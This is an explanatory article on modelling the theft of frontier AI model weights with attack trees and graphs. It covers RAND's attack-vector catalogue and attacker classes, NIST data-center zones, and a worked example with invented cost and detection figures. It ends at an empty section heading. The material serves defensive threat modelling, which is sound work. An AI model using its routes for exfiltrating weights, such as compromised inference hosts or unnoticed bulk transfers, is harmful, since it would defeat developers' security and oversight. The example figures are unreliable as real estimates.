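# Attack Trees and Attack Graphs for the Theft of Frontier AI Model Weights

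## Attack trees, attack graphs and the theft of model weights

Attack trees and attack graphs are diagrams of how an intruder could reach a goal. Security engineers draw them to find the ways into a system before an intruder does, and to decide which to close first. An attack tree starts from the goal and breaks it down into steps. An attack graph starts from the intruder's current position and follows each move that becomes possible from there. Here the goal is a working copy of the weights of a frontier AI model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time.

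### Why weights are an unusual target

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why they are worth stealing. At the time, GPT-4 had reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million to train, and Gemini Ultra had reportedly cost Google nearly $200 million, but running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The thief can then run the model without the owner's monitoring or restrictions, and the owner cannot recall the stolen copy.

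*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies the theft of another secret held by the same companies, their training methods and design know-how. A stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, whereas a stolen weight file works at once. But a recipe can leak in a conversation at a party, while weights are a discrete digital object that the owner can gather on a few guarded servers.

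Model weights are also very large. RAND put frontier models at terabytes in 2024 and expected them to grow. A thief of weights therefore has to move far more data than a thief of customer records. Part of a model is also worth far less than the whole, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, count size as one of the defender's two main advantages. The other is that a model server does predictable work, multiplying matrices and outputting text. The attacker's main advantage is that users expect to call the model an enormous number of times a day, so a great deal of data leaves the servers legitimately.

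That constant use sets weights apart from most valuable secrets. A company can lock a master encryption key in a vault and take it out twice a year, but it can't lock away a model that customers query around the clock. Encrypting the stored file helps, but the chips that produce each answer still have to work on a usable copy.

Model weights rarely exist in just one copy. RAND considered five environments where an owner has to protect them: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and installations that other organisations run on their own premises. Partners also hold copies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon deploys each provider's models in a dedicated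 account inside its own cloud, which the provider cannot enter. The safety of these copies depends largely on Amazon's defences, so an analysis that covers only the developer's own network will miss them.

### Where the weights live

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing environment of an AI data center into four zones. NIST first drew up this scheme for scientific supercomputers.

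In the **computing zone**, accelerators (graphics processors and similar chips) train models and run them for users. The weights are held in fast memory packaged with the chips. The **data storage zone** holds datasets and models. Training jobs also save frequent checkpoints, which are snapshots that contain the current weights and let a job resume after a hardware failure. Storage systems may also share models with outside parties.

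The **access zone** connects the rest of the system to the outside world. It authenticates users and administrators, passes customers' requests to the right servers, and contains transfer machines for moving large files in and out at high speed. Weights need not be stored there, but a copy stolen over the network would normally have to pass through it. Administrators use the **management zone** to configure machines, assign identities, schedule jobs and monitor logs. Even if it holds no weights, it is a valuable target because it controls the machines that do. One route that Guo and Tomlinson describe goes through the baseboard management controller, a small processor on each server that lets administrators operate the machine remotely, whatever state its operating system is in.

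Two common arrangements complicate the map. When several customers share the same accelerators, the model's owner, the building's operator and the other tenants all have reason to distrust one another. A developer may also spread one training run over several data centers, which puts long-distance links inside the perimeter. Guo and Tomlinson's draft leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to companion work, although it lists insiders and suppliers among the threats. Its four zones also don't cover a copy on a researcher's laptop.

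### What an attack tree is

Suppose a household keeps a bicycle chained up in a locked shed, and the owner also rides it to the shops. A thief's options look like this:

- Take the bicycle (OR)
  - Steal it from the shed (AND)
    - Open the shed (OR)
      - *a.* Force the door
      - *b.* Use the spare key under the flowerpot
    - Free the bicycle from its chain (OR)
      - *c.* Cut the chain
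      - *d.* Guess the combination of the chain's lock
  - *e.* Ride it away while it stands unlocked outside a shop

The goal at the top is the root. The thief needs only one of the branches under an OR gate, but all of the branches under an AND gate. The five lettered lines are the leaves, or basic attack steps, which the tree does not break down further. Whoever draws the tree chooses how much detail to include, and someone who sells padlocks would split *a* into a dozen methods.

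The thief succeeds when ((*a* or *b*) and (*c* or *d*)) or *e* is true. A minimal attack is a set of leaves that achieves the goal but would fail if any one leaf were removed. This tree has five minimal attacks: {*a*, *c*}, {*a*, *d*}, {*b*, *c*}, {*b*, *d*} and {*e*}. Forcing the door, fetching the key and cutting the chain would also get the bicycle, but that set is not minimal because the thief needs only one way through the door.

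An owner who buys a stronger shed door blocks only *a*, which leaves three of the five minimal attacks possible. To stop every attack in the tree, the owner has to block *e* and either both ways into the shed or both ways through the chain. Either choice is a control cut, a set of steps which, once blocked, leaves no complete attack in the model. A control cut does not account for attacks outside the model, such as carrying off the whole shed.

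*A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (Konsta, Spiga and colleagues, 2023) formally defines an attack tree as a triple (*N*, →, *n*₀), where *N* is a finite set of nodes and *n*₀ is the root. The relation → links a node to the collection of child nodes that refine it, contains no loops, and leads from the root to every node in the tree. A plain AND gate does not specify the order of steps, so some analysts add a sequential AND for cases where one step must precede another.

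The gates come from fault trees, which engineers use to trace a machine's failure back to the faults that could cause it. The fault-tree term for a minimal attack is "minimal cut set". Jonathan Weiss of Bell Laboratories brought the approach to security with the first threat tree, which *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such methods, reproduces. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier applied for a patent on attack trees in December 1996 and made them widely known three years later with *Attack Trees* (1999), an article in a programmers' magazine. The article first works through how to open a safe and then turns to PGP, a program for encrypting email. People's worries about PGP were mostly about the length of its encryption keys. The tree showed that an attacker had much easier options that longer keys would not prevent, such as recording the victim's keystrokes or tampering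 with the program on the victim's disk. Schneier also conceded that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack.

The engineering method does not fit theft perfectly, because machine parts fail by chance, whereas a thief looks for the weakest branch and takes it. This difference causes problems when analysts assign probabilities to the leaves.

### What an attack graph is

In an attack graph of the same theft, each node is a situation and each edge is a move that changes it. One path is "at the garden gate → holding the spare key → inside the shed → holding the bicycle". Konsta and colleagues define an attack graph as a tuple (*S*, →, *S*₀, *S*ₛ), where *S* is the set of states, → is the set of possible transitions between them, *S*₀ is the set of states in which an intruder may start, and *S*ₛ is the set of states in which the intruder has succeeded. An attack is any path from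 a starting state to a success state.

An attack graph shows the order of steps, such as getting a key before opening the door with it. It also shows preconditions, which most trees leave unstated. A graph can contain loops, as when a wrong guess at the combination returns the thief to the state before the guess. It can also have several goals, whereas a tree has a single goal, its root.

A leaf of an attack tree can be anything a person might do, so one tree can cover bribery, burglary and software flaws. A good tree is also small enough for a group to discuss. An attack graph suits a computer network, where access to one machine or account can lead to the next and there are thousands of possible moves. Konsta and colleagues describe manual modelling of large systems as tedious, error-prone and liable to leave things out, and much of the research on attack graphs is about generating them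 with software. For model weights, it is natural to use a tree for the whole theft and a graph beneath any branch that involves moving through a network, such as from an account to a server.

### RAND's catalogue of attack vectors

Attack trees and attack graphs are both built from attack methods. For model weights, the fullest public source of these is RAND's list of 38 attack vectors, which are methods that directly help an attacker reach, open or remove the weights. RAND sorted them into nine categories.

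| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Attacking software that lacks the latest patches; finding a zero-day, a flaw its vendor does not yet know of |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff; cracking passwords |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a login product |
| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | 3 | A wrong configuration; an additional, less secure copy |
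| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | A prompt that makes the server run code; training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; crossing into a network with no outside connection |
| Unauthorized physical access to systems | 7 | Planting a device; an armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment or code that the company uses |
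| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; getting an agent hired |

RAND included a vector if it met one of three criteria: there was evidence of real-world use, most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely, or several experts described uses that remain secret. Fifteen of the 38 vectors are physical, human or in the supply chain, areas that the NIST draft largely sets aside. RAND called the list illustrative and assumed that states have unpublished methods. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the list to training methods and know-how in 2026, they kept the nine categories and identified 44 vectors.

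Not every thief can use every vector, so RAND also defined five classes of attacker by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5.

| Class | Scale of a single operation | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
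| OC4 | 100 people of varied professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND used expert judgement to rate how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. It rated eight vectors as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that plans only against criminals could reasonably leave out all eight, but it would then be vulnerable to a state that used them.

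RAND's OC3 class includes both insiders and crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar level of investment, though they attack in different ways. An insider has far less money and expertise than a syndicate but starts with access that the syndicate would have to gain, so the two would begin at different nodes on an attack graph.

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five classes. For example, a system at SL3 can likely thwart OC3 attackers. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND asked for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It described SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. The scale has nonetheless become a design target. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built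 SL5 facilities for running trained models.

The catalogue does not show how the vectors combine. RAND assessed them one at a time and stated that this left out an attacker's ability to string them together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say of their own list that vectors are "individual techniques, not complete operations", and that a real campaign usually chains several from different categories. Thirty-eight vectors make 703 possible pairs, and the list gives no way to tell which of them end with a stolen model.

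The feasibility ratings have the same limitation. RAND counted a vector as successful if it directly advanced the attacker towards the weights, even if the theft also required other vectors. A rating of 5 for stolen credentials therefore does not mean that theft is likely. If that step is under an AND gate with a step the attacker cannot complete, that path to the weights fails despite the rating.

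Some of RAND's advice does imply gates. RAND warned that distinct vectors can be independent paths to the weights, so a thief can take a less secure copy however well the owner guards the main one. In an attack tree, those paths meet at an OR gate near the root. RAND's demand for independent layers of security is meant to create an AND gate, where the thief must defeat every layer. Drawing the tree lets a colleague check such advice branch by branch. An attack graph also shows where each step takes place. "Exploitation of exposed credentials" appears once in RAND's list, but a password for a partner's deployment account and a password for a server in the management zone give access to different systems, so they are different edges on a graph.

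## Drawing the tree from the thief's goal down

To join separate attack vectors into a tree, an analyst starts from what the thief wants and works down, asking at each node what would bring it about. Suppose that an invented developer keeps its best model in four places:

- The main file sits encrypted in a cloud storage bucket, and a separate key service controls the key that decrypts it.
- Inference hosts, the servers that run the model for customers, hold the weights decrypted in memory.
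- A research cluster in the developer's own building has a copy that some of the staff can read.
- A partner company has a copy on its own machines, which it guards less well.

The tree for this developer has only eight leaves, few enough to work through by hand.

### Wording the root

The root of the example is "a usable copy of the weights is outside the developer's control". "Access to the storage bucket", which a team that runs the cloud storage might prefer, would be both too broad and far too narrow. It is too broad because a thief who can open the bucket but cannot get the key has only an encrypted file. It is too narrow because the inference hosts, the research cluster and the partner all hold weights that a thief can take without accessing the bucket, so the tree would omit three of its four branches.

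The word "usable" needs a definition because, as Mantel and Probst (2019) argue, a single attacker goal allows several sensible criteria for success. Stealing half of a weight file might count, even if it is worth far less than the whole. A leak that takes years might not count because, as Rinberg and colleagues point out, the model may no longer be worth having by the time the thief has all of it. An alarm an hour after the last byte has left makes no difference, because the owner cannot recall the copy. In the example, the thief succeeds if a complete, decrypted copy arrives while the model is still worth stealing, even if the owner finds out later.

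A root that describes an outcome also makes it easier to find someone who can judge the tree. Paul (2014), in *Towards Automating the Construction & Maintenance of Attack Trees*, drew on the security assessment of Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, where the root was a "feared event" chosen for its effect on operations. Paul found it simple to assign such a root to one stakeholder, who could then discuss whether the branches were relevant and complete. Paul also proposed wording each root as the loss of a security property of an asset on a named entity. For weights, naming the entity can make the root too narrow again, as in "loss of confidentiality of the weights on the storage service".

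Sabotaging the model or stealing the training methods would be different goals, and Schneier gives each goal its own tree, though trees may share branches. A few trees can be enough. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), analysts of the Minuteman missile drew three, two for different kinds of unwanted launch and one for accidental ignition of the motor, and these gave a complete overview of a complex system.

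### Fixing the attacker and the boundary

The choice of attacker decides which branches matter. Schneier's bored graduate students will not usually resort to bribery or blackmail, whereas organised criminals will risk prison. The example assumes an OC3 attacker, either an insider or a team of about ten professionals. A military takeover, one of RAND's vectors, is beyond such a team, but the analyst should still keep that node, marked as ruled out. Shostack (2014), in *Threat Modeling*, gives this advice for attacks that some defence already prevents, so that later readers can see that somebody considered them. The advice also applies here, because the developer may one day have to plan against a state.

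The boundary determines whose systems belong in the tree. For this root, it has to include every place where the weights exist and everyone who can access them there. People can easily draw it too tightly. Shostack gives the example of an attacker who rapidly cools a computer's memory chips and removes them. The maker of a word processor sees this as a problem for the operating system, whose maker sees it as a problem for the hardware. A developer who reasoned the same way would leave out its cloud host, vendors and partners, even though a thief who steals the model from a partner has still achieved the goal. A developer that can't repair its cloud provider's servers can still decide what to store on them.

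The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the web's technical standards, has categories for such cases. "External" threats are those that a standard cannot resolve but that its users should know about. "Dependency" threats come from technologies that the standard relies on but does not control. Both kinds go into the written model, and so should anything the analyst decides to leave out of the analysis. Rinberg and colleagues mention development environments, stolen backups and side channels (physical signals that leak data) before narrowing their study to inference servers, so readers know where else to look for threats.

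### One branch for each copy

An analyst can divide the root in several ways. Shostack suggests physical access, software and people, or the stages of a product's life from design to disposal. Paul divides first by the state the system is in, then by type of asset, point of entry, threat and attacker. For weights, it makes sense to start with one branch for each copy. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a NIST draft by Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), similarly builds the analysis around selected data within a system. If the tree is divided by copy, a colleague can check its first level against an inventory, which isn't possible with a category such as "subvert software".

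The inventory therefore comes before the drawing. W3C recommends giving every component a short unique identifier and a dictionary entry. For weights, a useful entry would record who runs the machine, whether the copy is encrypted and who can reach it. Temporary copies are easy to forget. Paul admitted that the method devised after Galileo failed to capture attacks during development, such as the theft of design documents in transit between teams, and suggested an extra branch for them. For weights, that branch would cover the checkpoints saved during training. Paul also considered attacks during disposal, which for weights would involve discarded drives.

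A thief has to do three things with any copy: reach it, read it in plain form and remove it. Sometimes one step does more than one of these. Whoever runs code on an inference host has both reached the weights and found them decrypted. The example tree looks like this:

- A usable copy of the weights is outside the developer's control (OR)
  - Take the file in cloud storage (AND)
    - Reach the file (OR)
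      - **S** Steal an administrator session
      - **C** Obtain a storage-reader credential
    - Read it in plain form (OR)
      - **S** Steal an administrator session
      - **E** Exploit the key service
    - **T** Complete a bulk transfer unnoticed
  - Take the copy on an inference host (AND)
    - **H** Run code on the host
    - **T** Complete a bulk transfer unnoticed
  - Take the copy on the research cluster (AND)
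    - **I** Recruit an insider
    - **M** Carry out removable media
  - **P** Take a partner's weaker copy

### Choosing the gates

Choosing between OR and AND for a node is usually easy, but deciding whether an AND should be ordered is harder. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) illustrates that choice with a pickpocket. A pickpocket who relies on luck must already be walking beside the victim when a traffic accident happens, so that gate is ordered. One who relies on quick fingers always has them, so it is meaningless to ask whether they come before the walk, and a plain AND is right.

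The storage branch uses a plain AND for reaching, reading and removing the weights, because a thief could copy the encrypted file out first and get the key afterwards. An ordered AND that required those steps in sequence would exclude that theft. Ordered gates also make the later calculations harder. Budde and Stoelinga found efficient methods for trees with ordered gates and for trees with shared leaves, but left trees with both as an open problem. The example has shared leaves, so it uses only plain gates.

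Paul recommends putting AND gates as low in the tree as possible, because they make the branches beneath them depend on one another. In the example, the AND gates come directly below the copies, so a reader can study the research cluster without thinking about the bucket.

### Where to stop, and which steps to merge

Any leaf could be split further. For fault trees, NASA recommends splitting events until the dependencies between systems are visible or until failure data exist for the basic events, whichever is more detailed. The storage branch shows why dependencies matter. An analyst who stopped at "reach the file" and "read it in plain form" would see two separate obstacles. One level further down, the analyst would find that a stolen administrator session gets past both, because this developer's administrators can open the bucket and also tell the key service to decrypt.

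Failure data are harder to find for theft than for valves, so analysts usually have to use estimates instead. *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014) has a stopping rule better suited to attackers, which ends a branch at operations within the adversary's capabilities. If the adversary is a team of ten professionals who could plausibly exploit the key service, the analyst can leave E undivided. For a lone amateur, the analyst would have to extend the branch to show where the exploit came from.

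Another reason P is a single leaf is that the developer cannot see inside its partner's network. Schneier noted that anyone who reuses a tree needs only the values at its root. The partner could therefore analyse its own systems and pass on the result without revealing how its defences work.

S and T each appear twice in the outline, but each is one leaf with two parents, so the diagram is strictly a directed acyclic graph, in which branches can rejoin but never loop back. Two entries can be merged if one act by the thief would serve in both places, as a single stolen session does for S. Merging T requires a stronger assumption, that data from the bucket and data from the hosts leave through the same monitored exit. If the developer had two exits with separate monitoring, T would have to become two leaves.

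### The five minimal attacks

Written as a formula, the tree is:

Root = OR( AND( OR(S, C), OR(S, E), T ), AND(H, T), AND(I, M), P )

Budde and Stoelinga give three rules for finding minimal attacks. A leaf has one attack, consisting of itself. An OR node has all the attacks of its children. For an AND node, the analyst takes one attack from each child and merges them, in every possible combination. In the storage branch this works as follows:

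1. The attacks for reaching the file are {S} and {C}.
2. The attacks for reading it are {S} and {E}.
3. Merging one from each list gives {S}, {S, E}, {S, C} and {C, E}.
4. Adding the transfer gives {S, T}, {S, E, T}, {S, C, T} and {C, E, T}.
5. {S, E, T} and {S, C, T} both contain {S, T}, which is enough by itself, so they are not minimal.

The fifth step is necessary only because S is shared. In a tree without shared leaves, the three rules produce nothing but minimal attacks. The other branches need no such pruning, and the whole tree has five:

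| Minimal attack | The theft it describes |
|---|---|
| {S, T} | Use a stolen administrator session to decrypt the file, and transfer it unnoticed |
| {C, E, T} | Get the file with a storage-reader credential, defeat the key service, and transfer the file unnoticed |
| {H, T} | Run code on an inference host and transfer the weights unnoticed |
| {I, M} | Recruit an insider who carries the weights out on removable media |
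| {P} | Take the partner's weaker copy |

If the analyst had drawn S as two unrelated leaves, S₁ and S₂, the storage branch would have had four minimal attacks of three leaves each, and the whole tree would have had seven minimal attacks. The theft {S, T} would have appeared as {S₁, S₂, T}, as if the thief had to steal two sessions, and any estimate of the theft's cost would have counted the session twice.

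The number of leaves in an attack does not measure its difficulty. {P} is the shortest attack because nobody has split P into smaller steps. If the partner's tree had separate steps for reaching, reading and removing its copy, {P} might become several three-leaf attacks.

### Checking for what is missing

Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017), in *Is my attack tree correct?*, worked out what it means for a node's children to cover it. They model the system as a set of states with moves between them. Each node of the tree then has a precondition, the state of affairs before the attack, and a postcondition, the state the attacker has to reach. Let *G* be the set of all paths through the system that achieve a node's goal, and *R* the set of all paths that satisfy its children, combined through its gate. The authors define four properties:

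| Property | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Meet | *R* ∩ *G* ≠ ∅ | At least one path satisfies both the children and the goal |
| Under-Match | *R* ⊆ *G* | Every path that satisfies the children achieves the goal |
| Over-Match | *R* ⊇ *G* | The children cover every path that achieves the goal |
| Match | *R* = *G* | The children cover exactly the paths that achieve the goal |

In their example, a burglar wants to reach a safe undetected, and the tree shows one route through two doors and another through a window. If the building also has a window in the roof, the tree can keep Under-Match but loses Over-Match. The weights tree would lose Over-Match in the same way if it left out the partner's copy. Under-Match is enough for someone who only wants to find a way in, but a defender needs Over-Match because the thief may use the path that nobody drew. Audinot and colleagues expect a human-drawn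 tree to achieve a full Match only rarely. Experts usually work from example scenarios, which guarantees only Meet.

A proper test of these properties requires a model of every state the system can be in. In 2017, the team's software could handle rooms and doors, and they were still extending it to computers. A developer with thousands of machines, employees and outside partners will probably have to rely on less formal checks.

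One way to find missing branches is to check the inventory for copies that have none. RAND cited leaks from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, and counted at least one of them as the permanent loss of a leading model. Both companies had shared the leaked models with outsiders, so P represents a real risk.

Another check runs from the bottom up. NASA recommends such methods for ensuring completeness: the analyst picks a possible cause, asks "What happens if…?" and follows the effects upwards. RAND's nine categories of attack vector can supply the causes. Applied to the example, they expose a good many gaps:

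| RAND category | Leaves in the example | Examples of what has no leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | H, E | Code run on the research cluster |
| Compromising existing credentials | S, C | A stolen login for the research cluster |
| Undermining the access control system itself | E | A backdoor in the login system |
| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | P | A misconfigured bucket that needs no credential |
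| AI-specific attack vectors | H | Working out weights from the model's answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | None | Wiretaps and side channels |
| Unauthorized physical access to systems | None | Theft of a server or a drive |
| Supply chain attacks | P | Tampered hardware or code |
| Human intelligence | I | An agent who gets hired |

The example leaves these gaps to stay small. In a real tree, each gap would need either a leaf or a written reason for leaving it out. Distillation, RAND's term for training an imitation on the model's answers, can be left out because an imitation is not a copy of the weights and so falls outside this root. NASA warns that bottom-up methods can turn into filling in forms instead of proper analysis. This table carries the same risk, since H satisfies two rows but nobody has asked whether the hosts are the only machines where hostile code would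 matter.

Schneier suggests passing the tree to someone else and repeating the exercise, possibly over several months. Building a tree as a group may work less well. Shostack describes a team that drew a large set of trees about attacks on American elections. The members collected threats through brainstorming, reading and original research, but sorting the threats into a tree as a group didn't work, so individuals had to do it.

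### Common faults

Beginners often draw controls as if they were steps. A leaf must be something the thief does, so "encryption" should be replaced with what the thief must do about it, in this case "exploit the key service". Some authors add symbols for defences to an ordinary attack tree, but Shostack warns that this may make it too complex. Attack-defence trees have a separate kind of node for defences. Shostack also advises using active labels and cutting empty words, so that "attack via modifying file" becomes "modify file". Audinot and colleagues observe that labels usually describe what the attacker should achieve and leave out the starting situation. For example, "steal an administrator session" is a much easier step for somebody already on the office network than for a stranger on the internet.

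Mixed levels of detail are another fault. According to *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (2023), an analyst should be able to understand an attack at different levels of abstraction by reading down the tree. This isn't possible when one branch lists individual software flaws and the next is labelled "social engineering". Shostack found this fault in a published map of threats to SSL, the protocol that used to protect web traffic. The map had a large subtree for configuring servers and nothing comparable for the client side. The level of detail often reflects the author's expertise. Network engineers might draw twenty leaves under the inference host and only one to cover all the people involved. Some unevenness is unavoidable, as with P, but the analyst should mark such a leaf as unfinished.

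The most serious omission is usually the insider. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and RAND notes that insider threats span many of its categories, not only human intelligence. A single leaf marked "insider" is therefore not enough. The example has this weakness too, since I appears only under the research cluster. An administrator who turns thief already has the session an outsider would have to steal, and may know what the monitoring on bulk transfers misses. To find such cases, the analyst can ask of each leaf which employees could already do that step as part of their job.

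## Putting cost, skill and detection figures on each step

The example tree has five minimal attacks but doesn't show which one a thief would prefer. To compare them, an analyst attaches attributes to the leaves, such as what a step costs the thief and how likely the thief is to finish it unnoticed. Most of the work is deciding exactly what each figure means and then finding someone who can supply it.

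### Defining the attributes

*Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) shows that the question "What does the attack cost?" has several answers. In its scheme, a well-specified question has four parts: the notion (cost, time, skill and so on), the owner (whose cost), the modality (the minimum, maximum or average over the available options) and the execution (how to combine steps when the attacker needs all of them). Execution matters because two ten-day steps take ten days if two people work at the same time, but twenty if one step has to follow the other. For money, the analyst has to decide whether a tool bought for one step can be reused in another.

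Those four parts fix how the figures combine. Each leaf also needs a definition that two analysts would read in the same way. These would do for the example:

| Attribute | Definition for one leaf |
|---|---|
| Cost | Dollars an OC3 team spends on one attempt, including wages but not tools it already owned |
| Elapsed time | Calendar days from the start of the step to its completion |
| Skill | The level, from 1 to 5, of the most skilled person the step needs |
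| Probability of finishing undetected | The chance that a team attempting the step completes it and that no defender notices before the weights have left, if all earlier steps went unnoticed |

The cost figure is for a single attempt, so a team that needs three attempts pays it three times. Elapsed time is recorded separately from working time, because ten people can do 100 person-days of work in ten days. For the transfer step, elapsed time depends on file size and available bandwidth.

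Skill levels only rank skill, so two steps at level 2 don't add up to level 4. Each level also needs a description, or analysts may rate the same step differently. In the example, someone at level 1 can follow instructions, and someone at level 2 is a competent professional with public tools. Someone at level 3 can adapt those tools to an unfamiliar target, someone at level 4 can find and exploit an unpublished flaw, and someone at level 5 has knowledge years ahead of the public. These levels describe one person, while RAND's OC classes describe a whole operation, so an OC3 team may well include a level 4 specialist.

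The difficulty of an attack is easy to confuse with its chance of being detected. *Modelling Cyber-Security Experts' Decision Making Processes using Aggregation Operators* (2016) reports an exercise at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, in which 39 experts rated 26 security components, mainly on how difficult it would be to attack or evade each one "without being noticed". A high rating could therefore mean that the attack is hard, or that it is easy but likely to be noticed. *Exploring how Component Factors and their Uncertainty Affect Judgements of Risk* (Ellerby, McCulloch and colleagues, 2019) analysed ratings from 38 experts in GCHQ's information security arm, who judged overall difficulty and the ease of going unnoticed separately. Other things being equal, the experts rated an attack as harder if it was easier to carry out unnoticed. A thief may therefore have to choose between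 an easy step and one that is likely to go unnoticed, and a single combined score would hide that choice.

The probability in the table still combines the chance of completing the step with the chance of staying unnoticed. A value of 0.3 could mean that half of all attempts succeed and 60% of those successes go unnoticed. An analyst who has separate evidence on each should record the two figures separately.

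Experts can understand even a specific question in different ways. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), seven experts estimated a crime group's chance of developing and deploying malware with an AI model's help, and some interpreted the question differently from the rest. It is worth testing the wording on a few people before collecting any numbers.

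### Figures for the example

All the values below are invented to make the later calculations easy to follow. They are not estimates of what it would take to steal model weights from any real developer.

| Leaf | Step | Cost ($ thousand) | Probability of finishing undetected | Skill (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Steal an administrator session | 300 | 0.3 | 3 |
| C | Obtain a storage-reader credential | 100 | 0.6 | 2 |
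| E | Exploit the key service | 400 | 0.2 | 4 |
| T | Complete a bulk transfer unnoticed | 200 | 0.5 | 3 |
| H | Run code on an inference host | 600 | 0.3 | 4 |
| I | Recruit an insider | 900 | 0.2 | 3 |
| M | Carry out removable media | 100 | 0.7 | 1 |
| P | Take a partner's weaker copy | 700 | 0.25 | 2 |

P's figures cover the entire theft from the partner, which is why it costs so much for a step that needs so little skill.

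Every leaf needs a value, and software may fill in any that are missing. *ADTool* (2013) describes a program of the same name that starts each leaf at the worst value for the attacker, such as infinite cost or the maximum skill level. If a defender forgets to enter a leaf's cost, that step would appear to be one no thief could afford.

### How RAND obtained its feasibility scores

RAND's table of feasibility scores is an obvious source of real figures on the theft of weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts to produce it. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six worked on information security for the government, and six were prominent in the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations and two specialists in insider threats.

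The experts first gave their own estimates. RAND then showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections over further rounds. Last, it held workshops where experts could respond to one another. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to start with the scores they thought were wrong. A score that drew no objections may therefore mean that experts widely agreed with it, or just that few of them looked at it.

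Some experts answered with ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND could not simply average the answers. RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. It also overruled opinions that contradicted known cases, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something its members had already done.

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They differed little on ordinary digital intrusion but widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence operations, and unusual ways of reaching data or networks, especially side channels. Most agreed that there was substantial uncertainty about attacks specific to AI. The scores are therefore most reliable for criminals who break in through software, and much less reliable for a state that plants hardware or recruits staff.

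An analyst can't copy a score directly onto a leaf. RAND told its experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 protection, facing a single operation by whichever member of the attacker class was best at that vector. A developer with stronger defences would need lower figures. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success, so a 20% chance per attempt becomes 67% over five independent attempts. The scores also reflect whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk, so an analyst who puts one beside a cost label counts the cost twice.

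Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected binary feasibility ratings from 20 experts for their 2026 study of training methods and know-how, then combined the ratings and converted them to a five-point scale. A 3 in their results could mean that the experts were evenly split, whereas a 3 in the 2024 table is meant to indicate a middling chance.

### Full cost and marginal cost

Security analysts often measure a step by the price of the capability it requires. RAND gives the example of an estimate of $500,000 to buy or develop a way of running code on a victim's machine through the Chrome browser. It warns that such a figure is a poor guide to a state's costs, because states build these capabilities routinely and can use them many times. A state's marginal cost for another attack is therefore much lower than the full cost of developing the capability.

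An exploit can stay useful for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND study that found an average of 6.9 years between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider disclosing it. During that time, each new operation using the exploit mainly requires staff time and risks revealing the exploit to the victim.

A cost label therefore depends on both the step and the attacker. In the example, E costs $400,000 for an OC3 team that doesn't yet have an exploit for the key service. For a state that already has one, E might cost $20,000. If no other label changed, the cost of {C, E, T} would fall from $700,000 to $320,000, which is less than the $500,000 for {S, T}. A thief choosing between the two by cost would then go through the key service instead of stealing an administrator session.

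The analyst needs a separate set of labels for each class of attacker, with a note of what that attacker already has. Halving every label for states would not be enough, because a state may have exploits for some products and none for others. A developer that relies on an attack's full cost to deter theft may be safe only from thieves who start from nothing.

### Exploit prices, red-team exercises and incident records

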